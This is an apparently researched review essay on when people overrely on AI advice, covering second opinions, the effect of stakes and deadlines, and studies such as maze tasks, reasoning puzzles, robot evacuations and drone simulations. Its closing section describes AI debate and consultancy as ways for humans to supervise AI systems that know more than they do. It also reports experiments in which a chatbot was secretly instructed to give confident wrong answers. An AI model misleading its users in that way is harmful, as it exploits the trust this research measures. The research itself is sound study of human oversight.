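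There is some evidence that conflict can lower trust selectively, in bad advice more than in good. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Participants followed fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. But this comparison covers only wrong answers, for which three of the 12 explanations contained contradictions. People might have been just as quick to drop a right answer if its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction inside an explanation also gives the reader something specific to check, which a bare "negative" from a stranger does not.

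The quality of the alternative may matter too. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI explained why its choice was better than another option. People relied on its wrong choices about as much as when it explained its choice alone. The researchers suspect this was because the other option was even worse than the AI's wrong choice. The explanation also supported the AI's choice, so it was a weak form of dissent.

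### When an unselective drop is worth having

Defenders of second opinions can accept all of this and still recommend them, because accuracy counts every error equally and some errors do much more harm than others. Lu and colleagues themselves say that the fall in overreliance could be highly desirable where the stakes are high. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives an example from community health work in India. A health worker who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose, whereas one who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing.

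In Experiment 1, with the most agreeing peers, a second opinion reduced overreliance by 11.97 points and increased underreliance by 6.10. The table applies those changes to 1,000 cases at different levels of AI accuracy. The last column shows how many times worse a missed AI error must be than a rejected right answer for the second opinion to do more good than harm.

| AI accuracy | Fewer wrong answers followed | More right answers rejected | Break-even cost ratio |
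| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 30 | 46 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 12 | 55 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 6 | 58 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 60 | 50 |

If the two errors are equally harmful, a second opinion reduces total harm only when the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. If acting on a wrong answer is instead 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a second opinion on a 90% accurate AI prevents 12 × 20 = 240 units of harm and adds 55. At 99% accuracy it prevents 24 and adds 60, a net loss. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI, which nobody has tested here, and it leaves out the cost of the second opinion.

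The argument is sound, but it applies only when rejecting the AI's advice is safe, as it is when the health worker can call her supervisor. In many yes-or-no decisions, rejecting the advice isn't safe. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's correct warning of cancer misses a cancer, just like one who accepts a false all-clear. The harm depends on whether the radiologist misses a cancer or diagnoses one that isn't there, so relying less on the AI in general will cause some of the serious errors while preventing others.

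Simpler methods than a second recommendation can also make people follow an AI less often, whether or not it is right. Kokje and colleagues reduced the use of both correct and incorrect AI advice by delaying it and showing it selectively.

An organization that has already paid for a second person might get better decisions by not showing that person's opinion to the first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only when they differ. In the film-review task, the AI was right 75% of the time and unaided crowd workers 64%. If everyone's errors were unrelated, this arrangement would be right about 76% of the time and would need the second person in 43% of cases. That is barely better than the AI alone, but it is better than the roughly 71% that the regression predicts for a typical participant who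 saw the AI's advice.

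## The view that higher stakes make people check the AI

Checking an AI's advice takes effort, and people with little to gain from a right answer may skip it. On this view, people overrely partly by choice, and they will check more when more depends on the answer. Unlike a second recommendation, higher stakes add no information about the case, so they can help only if people find the AI's errors themselves.

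Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set out this cost-benefit account. They took from behavioral economics the idea that people weigh the likely reward for mental effort against the time and strain it takes. One of their examples is that people rarely pick a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

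### When checking pays

In its simplest form, the account holds that people check when:

Chance that the AI is wrong × chance that a check fixes the error × stakes > effort

Here the stakes are how much more a person gets for a right answer than for a wrong one, and effort is how much they would pay to avoid the work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with a maze task. In training, the AI picked the wrong exit from one maze in five, and the base pay came to 20 cents a minute. Assuming a check always fixes an error, checking gains 0.2 cents on average if a right answer earns a bonus of 1 cent. At the base pay, that is worth less than a second of the person's time, and no one can trace a path through a large maze that fast. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking gains 10 cents on average, which is worth 30 seconds, and some people might be able to trace the path in that time.

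Checking can also lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and checking every case fixes 12 of the 20 errors but spoils 4 of the 80 right answers. The net gain is 8 right answers, so each check is worth 1.6 cents when 20 cents are at stake per case and 16 cents when $2 is at stake. If checking spoiled 12 right answers, the net gain would be zero, and no stakes would be high enough to justify it. Higher stakes give people a reason to try harder, but the extra effort makes them more selective only if they can tell right answers from wrong ones when they check.

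Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, treat the decision as a choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the case alone. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ stakes

A person might have an 85% chance of being right alone, while the AI has a 75% chance. If the effort of working alone is worth 3 cents and the stakes are 20 cents, the right-hand side is 85% − 15% = 70%, so the person accepts the AI's answer despite being more likely to be right than the AI is. At stakes of $1, the right-hand side is 82%, so the person works alone. Someone with only a 70% chance of being right should accept the AI's answer however high the stakes. In this version of the account, higher stakes change behavior only when the person would do better than the AI.

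The change may also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. In the model, small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker go from checking carefully to not checking. Stakes should work in much the same way, so a bonus might have no effect until it outweighs the effort of checking, and a large effect just past that point.

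This makes the account hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed experiment on a bonus that was too small. A fair test needs a separate measure of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to one by offering people less money for an easier version of the maze task. Participants gave up about 2 cents more per maze for an explanation drawn on the maze than for one written out as directions ("left, up, right"). So people will give up money to avoid mental effort, and in this task the amount was small enough for an ordinary bonus to exceed it.

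### A fifty-fold bonus for solving mazes

In the bonus experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 online participants looked for the way out of large mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. Participants earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

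Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was high. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). These figures appear to be in log-odds. If so, the higher bonus cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 60%. Participants got no feedback during the test, so the bonus must have had this effect without any learning from feedback.

Showing the path had a larger effect than raising the bonus fifty-fold (2.47 against 0.93). That fits the account, since a line through a wall makes an error much easier to find. In a separate exploratory experiment with no bonus, 15 people saw the path turn blue wherever it continued past a wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. People seem to check even when the stakes are low if checking takes almost no effort.

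The experiment is good evidence that money can reduce overreliance but weaker evidence that it improves decisions, because the researchers report how the bonus changed acceptance of wrong suggestions but not of right ones. Tracing a maze to its exit shows whether a suggestion is right, so most people who checked a right suggestion would have kept it. But in pilot tests people got 83.5% right without help, hardly better than the AI's 80%, so some of those who worked harder may have replaced a right suggestion with a wrong answer.

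The published procedure also implies that each person saw only about four wrong suggestions, or two at each bonus level. Everyone experienced both bonuses, which made the difference hard to miss, whereas a loan officer whose decisions always matter has no 1-cent decisions to compare them with.

If the result holds more widely, studies of overreliance may overstate it, because most use tasks where little depends on the answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite the maze experiment when they suggest that participants may agree with AI more in the laboratory than they would at work. Wrong answers had no consequences in their own experiments.

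### A chatbot that was wrong about half the time

The best evidence for selective checking comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which studies "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

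In their third experiment, 450 online participants could consult a chatbot on six of the seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation. The remaining puzzle, placed at random in the series, came without the chatbot to measure how well people did alone.

Of the participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback. The first two rows of the table cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, while the accuracy figures cover all participants.

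| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with a bonus and feedback overrode wrong advice more than twice as often, and they also followed right advice slightly more often. Both differences were statistically significant. With an AI that is right on 70 of 100 cases, the same changes would add about 3 right answers from following right advice more often and up to 7 from overriding wrong advice more often.

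General wariness cannot explain this pattern, since wary people would have dropped right advice as well, as participants did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

Even with money at stake and a record of their mistakes in front of them, people still followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers. When they did override one, they usually chose the right answer. They replaced 37% of all the wrong answers they received with the right answer and only about 5% with another wrong one.

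### How much of the gain came from checking?

The last row of the table complicates the result. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle that came without a chatbot, so people were simply solving puzzles better. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose by only 15 points. Subtracting one row from another gives a comparison that Shaw and Nave do not make themselves:

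| Difference from accuracy with no chatbot | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot right | +26 points | +17 points |
| Chatbot wrong | −12 points | −19 points |

By this measure, a faulty chatbot did more damage when the stakes were higher, 19 points instead of 12. The increase is uncertain because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Based on the published standard errors, its margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the damage may not have grown at all, though there is no sign that it shrank.

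People working alone were more accurate with a bonus and feedback, but a faulty chatbot reduced accuracy by about the same proportion either way. Without the bonus and feedback, accuracy with the chatbot was 72% of what people achieved alone; with them, it was 71%.

A defender of the view can fairly reply that thinking harder and checking harder are the same thing here, because solving the puzzle is the only real way to check the chatbot's answer. This explains why overrides increased. But if people had used all of their improved ability to check, a faulty chatbot would not have hurt their performance, because they would have worked out the answer, seen that the chatbot's was different and kept their own. Instead, many of them seem to have consulted the chatbot before they had an answer to compare.

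The chatbot also became less useful overall. Without a bonus or feedback, people averaged 49.6% right when a chatbot was available, 7 points better than alone. With both, people averaged 63.3% when it was available, about 1 point worse than alone, so they would have done just as well to ignore it. This chatbot was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, and a better one would still have helped.

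Other results in the experiment support the same conclusion. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by similar amounts when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, and the difference was not significant. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the accuracy gap between right and wrong advice narrowed only from 50 points to 44.

The override rates have their own weakness, because people chose when to open the chat. Someone who wants the bonus may solve a puzzle first and consult the chatbot to confirm the answer, while someone with nothing to gain may open it straight away. Part of the rise in overrides could therefore come from the two groups consulting the chatbot on different puzzles and for different reasons. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, since they include every puzzle, whether or not the person asked for help.

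### Money or feedback?

Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback to the same people, so we can't tell from their experiment which of them mattered. Feedback could explain much of the effect. A participant who copies the chatbot's answer and immediately sees that it was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes, and also that the obvious answer to these puzzles is often a trap. Either lesson would encourage people to override the chatbot even without a bonus. The distinction matters outside the laboratory because many people who make important decisions don't learn whether they were right until months later, if at all. Testing one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback would have separated the two effects.

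Another set of experiments changed only the payment. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that an AI was likely to get wrong, and the AI they used almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the experiments, with 2,508 people in all, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

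In the first of the three experiments, the payment reduced requests for the AI's help from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six, and right answers among people with access to the AI rose from 10% to 17%. In the second, participants saw a reminder of the payment before every question. Requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53, and right answers rose from 11% to 16%. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Right answers still rose, from 7% to 14%, so the payment made people reject some advice they had seen.

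These results fill a gap in the evidence from the puzzles. In the second experiment, the payment did not help people without the AI, who got 28% right without the payment and 27% with it. The improvement among people who had the AI must have come from how they used it, not from a general increase in effort. In the first experiment, however, the payment also helped people without the AI, who went from 28% right to 33%.

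The experiments cannot show whether people became more selective about the AI's advice or just used it less. When an AI is nearly always wrong, using it less improves accuracy, even if people don't check its answers more. The effect was also small compared with the remaining harm. With money at stake, people in the first two experiments who could consult the AI got 16% or 17% right, while those who could not got 27% to 33% right.

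How an organization pays people may matter as much as how much it pays them. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help, under three payment schemes with the same maximum of £1.80. One group earned £0.06 for each right answer. A second earned £0.03 for each right answer, plus another £0.03 if they reached it without accepting the AI's answer. A third also earned £0.03 for each right answer, but their bonus for working independently was £0.06 and applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low.

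The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The bonus on every image led people to pursue the reward at the expense of their performance. Since the maximum payment was the same throughout, this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the size of the stakes. It does suggest that an incentive can be selective even when people are poor at spotting errors, as long as the AI's confidence shows where errors are likely.

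### Do people avoid algorithms when the consequences are grave?

Even people who don't check AI advice might follow less of it when more depends on it, because they don't want a machine to make grave decisions. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to imagine running a business that could use either an algorithm or a human expert to provide its service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the expert 60%, and they earned €4 if the service succeeded.

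Each student considered one of six services. Of those whose service was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal case files, 50.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% of those whose service was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. The difference was significant and in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted. Broadly in line with the cost-benefit account, they had expected grave consequences to make students think harder and notice that the algorithm was the better choice.

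The six services differ in more than gravity. Whatever the instructions said, students may have doubted that a self-driving car outperforms a chauffeur but easily believed the same claim about weather forecasts. The services also didn't divide cleanly into grave and trivial, since students rated choosing recipes 7.9 out of 10 for gravity, not far below criminal case files at 8.7.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, addressed this by varying only the importance of a single business decision in a study of 150 students. Among those who read that little depended on the decision, 82.7% chose the algorithm, compared with 69.3% of those who read that the company's survival was at risk. The success rates were again 70% and 60%. The difference was in the same direction as before, but it was smaller and narrowly missed the usual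 threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

This aversion is not selective, because the students chose between two advisers before either had given any advice, so they could not keep the good advice and reject the bad. Turning away from the more accurate adviser lowered their expected success rate, but only from about 67% to 65% in the first experiment and from 68% to 67% in the second.

Overreliance could therefore fall at high stakes because people check the advice carefully or because they are generally reluctant to use algorithms. Only their acceptance of correct advice can distinguish these explanations. That acceptance rose in the puzzle experiment, which is strong evidence against reluctance as the explanation there. Either explanation remains possible for the mazes and the film questions.

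These two experiments may also not have raised the stakes in the sense the account requires. The students earned the same for a success whether the scenario involved people's lives or their lunches, so the grave consequences fell only on imaginary customers and companies. Choosing well also took the same effort in both cases. Pay and imagined harm may affect people differently, and the diagnosis experiment in *Raising the Stakes*, which raised both at once, provides some of the evidence for the opposite view.

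## The view that higher stakes do not reduce deference and can increase it

Higher stakes can make people try harder without making them better at spotting an AI's errors. On this view, someone who has more to lose but can't tell whether the advice is right becomes anxious as well as careful, and may end the uncertainty by following it. Decisions then take longer but are no more accurate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a cost-benefit account, which predicts that a bonus will have no effect when people can't find the AI's errors. The stronger version of this view predicts that higher stakes increase overreliance, so it has to explain why they would.

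### Anxiety and blame

Higher stakes may increase deference by making people anxious. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported that anxious people sought and followed advice more than people in a neutral mood, because anxiety lowered their self-confidence. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

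Another reason is that a person who follows advice and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with the adviser. *Taking advice* (1997) found that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, apparently to share responsibility when an error was risky.

Anxiety can increase deference even when no one else is involved, but sharing blame requires an adviser who can plausibly take some of it, and an AI may be poorly suited to that. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, 806 people considered medical and financial decisions and saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithms. In a sales forecasting experiment by Aschauer and co-authors, experienced managers preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, whom they could blame, unless they thought the algorithm was socially competent. *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the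 algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which managers saw responsibility differently when working with an AI rather than a person, but only if the scenario involved unethical conduct.

Someone who follows an AI out of anxiety or fear of blame should accept more of its advice, both right and wrong, so RAIR should rise while RSR falls. If the AI is more accurate than the person, decisions could improve.

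### Longer decisions, more overreliance

In his bone-disease experiment, Johnson predicted that participants with more at stake would take longer, diagnose more accurately, overrely less on the AI and trust it less. They did take longer, but none of his other predictions held.

Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded eight, mostly for low engagement, leaving a small sample of 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 X-rays. With its advice on screen, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group (d = 0.44) but was no more accurate. It also overrelied on the AI more (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). The table gives group medians for the other measures.

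| Measure | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSR | 42% | 33% | 0.054 |
| RAIR | 61% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.38 | 3.38 | 0.23 |
| Importance of the diagnoses (out of 5) | 5 | 5 | 0.69 |

RSR fell and RAIR rose at higher stakes, which fits the idea of general deference, but the evidence is thin. A randomly chosen person from the low-stakes group would have a higher RSR than one from the high-stakes group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

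The overreliance result is also borderline. With 52 people, an r of 0.27 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The fall in RSR has the same effect size, so the evidence for the two results is about equally strong, although Johnson calls the first significant and the second a trend. Overreliance was also one of three performance measures that he compared between the groups, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. Johnson reports the difference in time as significant too, but an effect of that size in groups this small would normally give a p-value of about 0.12.

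### What the extra time did

Johnson then examined individual decisions in which the participant's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of decision time was associated with 3.09 times the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis. Raised stakes multiplied that odds ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so decision time had almost no association with keeping a correct diagnosis in the raised-stakes group.

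Suppose a low-stakes participant working at an average pace has a 42% chance of keeping a right answer when the AI is wrong. At a pace one standard deviation slower, the chance is about 69%. A raised-stakes participant with a 33% chance at an average pace would still have a 33% chance at the slower pace.

Johnson's estimates show that when stakes were raised, longer deliberation no longer protected participants from deferring to incorrect AI advice, but it did not make them more likely to defer. His abstract overstates this result when it describes them as "increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased".

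In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were also less likely to accept a correction when the AI was right (odds ratio 0.58), so taking longer was not a sign of good judgment. They seem to have stuck to their own answers more, whether right or wrong. Because participants chose how long to take, the extra time may reflect the difficulty of a case or a person's doubts about it.

### Were the stakes really higher?

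Johnson changed the bonus, the disease description and the accuracy target together. The low-stakes group earned the full bonus at 75% accuracy and a reduced bonus between 60% and 75%. The raised-stakes group needed 90% for the full bonus and at least 75% to earn any bonus at all.

These targets changed how much participants could earn by copying the AI, which was right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank evenly between the two limits, a low-stakes participant who followed every recommendation would have earned £1.00 of the £1.50, while a raised-stakes participant who did the same would have earned nothing. Participants could have worked this out, because the 20 practice cases came with the correct diagnoses and the AI was wrong on 6 of them. The raised-stakes participants therefore had more reason to improve on the AI, yet they copied its errors more, which is hard to explain as a sensible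 response to the payment.

The 90% target could also have seemed unreachable. People who believe they have already lost a bonus have no financial reason to care about the next case. The longer decision times are evidence against this explanation, though people struggling with a target they could not reach might also have taken longer.

It is also unclear whether participants felt that more was at stake. The median rating of importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. The raised-stakes group may not have seen its task as more important, or the scale may have been unable to show a difference because the low-stakes group's median was already at the maximum. Johnson's conclusions about "perceived stakes" therefore rest on what he told participants and how long they took, with no direct evidence that their perceptions changed.

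Johnson suggests that participants could not verify their own diagnoses and, under pressure, deferred to the AI out of inertia or to spread responsibility. A wish to share blame seems an unlikely motive, because the participants were anonymous, the creatures they diagnosed were imaginary, and the bonus was at risk whoever was at fault. Self-doubt is more plausible, but Johnson reports no measure of self-doubt or of concern about blame.

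### Two versions of the hotel-review experiment

The other main test of this view, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), reports different results in its two versions. It asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The first version, from 2024, claimed in its title that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. The 2025 revision has a neutral title, a new experiment and mostly negative findings.

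In the first version, RSR improved by 0.03 when more money was at stake. This was significant across both experiments (161 participants) but not in the second alone. RAIR was 0.02 lower, which was not significant, and the estimated effect on accuracy was 0.00, so even the version with the optimistic title found no improvement in final decisions. Its RSR figures are also hard to compare with those of other studies. They start from about 0.07, whereas Schemmer and colleagues found 0.72 on the same kind of task, probably because Haduong and Smith divided by all the reviews instead of only the relevant ones.

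For the revised version, 302 people judged 24 reviews each, answering before and after the AI's advice. They judged eight reviews under each of three conditions, in random order. In the baseline condition, they earned $0.50 for each right answer. Under payment pressure, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong one, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. Under time pressure, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the $0.50. The AI was right on half the reviews in every condition.

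About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw highlights on the words in the review that had influenced the verdict, and the rest saw a short justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT justified whichever verdict it received, so wrong verdicts came with arguments too.

| Explanation | Effect of payment pressure on RSR | Effect on RAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fell by 6 points | Little change |
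| Highlighted words | No change | Rose |
| Written justification | Fell by 8 points | Fell by 5 points |

Haduong and Smith do not test the significance of each of these changes separately. Their regressions combine payment and time pressure into a single "pressure" variable, which lowered RSR by 0.043 (p < 0.001) and accuracy by 0.016 (p = 0.007). Its effect on RAIR, −0.022, was not significant (p = 0.078). Their discussion of the regressions leaves out the RSR result, which is the strongest evidence in the study that pressure increases overreliance. Since time pressure had the larger effects, it may account for much of the harm in these estimates, and payment for little of it.

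The harm was also small. Unaided people get about 55% of such reviews right, so with an AI that is wrong half the time, RSR applies to only about 27 reviews in 100. A 6-point fall in RSR therefore loses fewer than two right answers per 100 reviews. Accuracy was almost unchanged under payment pressure, rising slightly when there was no explanation and falling slightly with the written one.

Under payment pressure, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they had little evidence to reason from. Some looked for typos, others looked for specific details or "tried to feel human emotions", and several admitted to guessing. By contrast, anyone who thought hard enough could solve the puzzles that Shaw and Nave used.

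However, the results don't look much like people deferring to the AI. Deference would have raised RAIR, but in the group with written justifications, RAIR fell along with RSR. Those participants switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones more often, but they also kept their own wrong answers more often when the AI was right. Some of this may be noise, because RSR could be measured on only about two reviews per person in each condition.

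### Pressure from the clock

Emergencies usually combine high stakes with a deadline. Higher stakes should give people more reason to check the AI's advice, but a deadline should leave them less time to do it. Someone who would trace every line of a maze for a 50-cent bonus may not do it with ten seconds left.

In the hotel-review experiment, the time limit reduced both RSR and RAIR for people who saw either kind of explanation, and slightly reduced accuracy. Participants rushed more than they had to, taking about 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit and about 30 seconds with no limit. One participant wrote of the timed reviews: "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

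This is the clearest case of pressure increasing dependence on an AI, but the pressure came from a deadline, and the money at stake for a right answer was the same as in the baseline condition. It's a reason to be careful with any study that raises the stakes and sets a deadline at the same time, because the deadline alone could explain an increase in dependence.

### A robot in a staged fire

The best-known study of this kind is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot guided volunteers to a conference room, and for half of them it performed poorly on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had entered through, and all 26 followed it.

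The team also ran smaller follow-up studies, for a total of 42 volunteers. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people still followed the robot after an experimenter told them it was broken. Some followed it even when it directed them toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency.

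The experiment does not show that the emergency increased deference, because it had no comparison group without an emergency. Following the robot to the back exit may not have been a mistake, since the familiar route was full of smoke. The dark room was a better test of faulty advice, but it was part of the exploratory follow-ups. The researchers also considered that volunteers might have known there was no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

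The same team has also published contrary evidence. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online participants find their way out of a virtual building twice, and each time they could choose to use a robot guide. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus for a quick exit. In another, 129 people read that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The last two rows of the table cover people who had used the robot the first time.

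| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the robot the first time | 85% | 70% |
| Used it again after it had led them well | 83% | 97% |
| Used it again after it had led them badly | 70% | 52% |

Fewer people relied on the robot at first in an imagined emergency, where their lives depended on it, than when money was at stake. Many of those who refused its help said they would not trust a machine with their survival, which resembles the aversion to algorithms that Filiz and colleagues found in grave scenarios. More surprisingly, people in the emergency were also more selective. A robot's earlier performance changed its later use by 45 points in the emergency, compared with a nonsignificant 13 points when money was at stake.

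These were separate experiments with different robots, and the emergency robot had waving arms and a sign. The emergency group also had less real money at stake, because its pay was fixed. The comparison is therefore rough, but it does not support the idea that more serious consequences make people defer. It may matter that these participants had seen the robot fail at the task they were about to repeat, a warning that someone looking at an ambiguous X-ray does not get.

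### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice they had almost no way to check. Participants in a drone-warfare simulation were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking them as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

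The robot told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 people). Their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% on these trials in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

Even a vivid reminder of dead children did not stop people from accepting random advice. We can't tell whether it made them accept more, because no group performed the same task with trivial consequences. The first experiment's figures imply an RSR of about 47%, close to the 49% that Tsuchiya and Baba found when a single AI advised people about strangers' incomes. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but nothing here suggests that lethal consequences produced unusual deference.

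The closest thing to a comparison of stakes within the experiments suggests that higher stakes reduce deference. Participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first identified civilians and deferring to the robot meant attacking people they had thought innocent. The odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high when they had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

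People seem to have deferred because they doubted themselves and had misplaced faith in the robot's ability. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them (49% against 66% in the first experiment). People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and participants in the second experiment thought it was better at the task than they were. These findings give little support to the idea that people deferred to share blame, although the researchers did not measure blame directly.

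People may defer less when the question is a moral one. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, participants often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These are self-reports, and someone who had given in might not say so. But a person can distrust a computer's morals and still assume that it sees better than they do, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants were asking the machine only what it had seen.

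## Whether people can tell which of two recommendations is right

A conflicting recommendation and higher stakes both give people a reason to check a case again, but checking again is much more likely to help them spot a wrong maze exit than a fake hotel review. People who can't find the answer themselves can only guess which of two conflicting recommendations is right, and having more money at stake only makes them take longer to guess.

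A second recommendation might help people tell which one is right if it comes with reasons. The peers in Lu and colleagues' experiments gave only a one-word verdict, which left readers nothing to check. An argument can contain a quotation, a fact or a visible mistake that readers can check. Researchers have tested how well people choose between two opposing arguments, as a possible way to supervise AI systems that know more than their users.

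### One adviser or two

In AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed the method in 2018, hoping it would favor the truth because refuting a lie should be easier than telling a convincing one. In some experiments, skilled people stand in for the AIs.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. This adviser, the consultant, tries to persuade the judge of a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time.

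Suppose a question has two possible answers and the consultant argues for the wrong one. A debate on the same question keeps that argument and adds an opponent who argues for the correct answer, so the difference in the judge's accuracy is the effect of adding a correct opposing case to faulty advice. When the consultant is right, a debate adds a wrong opposing case, and the difference is the accuracy lost by using debate. The overall gap between debate and consultancy is the average of these two effects.

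Debaters also rebut each other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a case for each answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues separated the two effects with "double consultancy", in which a judge reads independent cases for both answers side by side. Any further gain from debate must then come from rebuttal. Their judges were language models, however, and nobody seems to have compared single consultancy, double consultancy and debate with human judges.

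### A story the judge cannot read

The best-known positive result comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about and judge hard questions on science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

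Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). They were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the consultant argued for the right one. Adding a correct opposing case therefore raised accuracy by about 24 points, while adding a wrong one lowered it by about 4, so these judges could usually tell which side was right.

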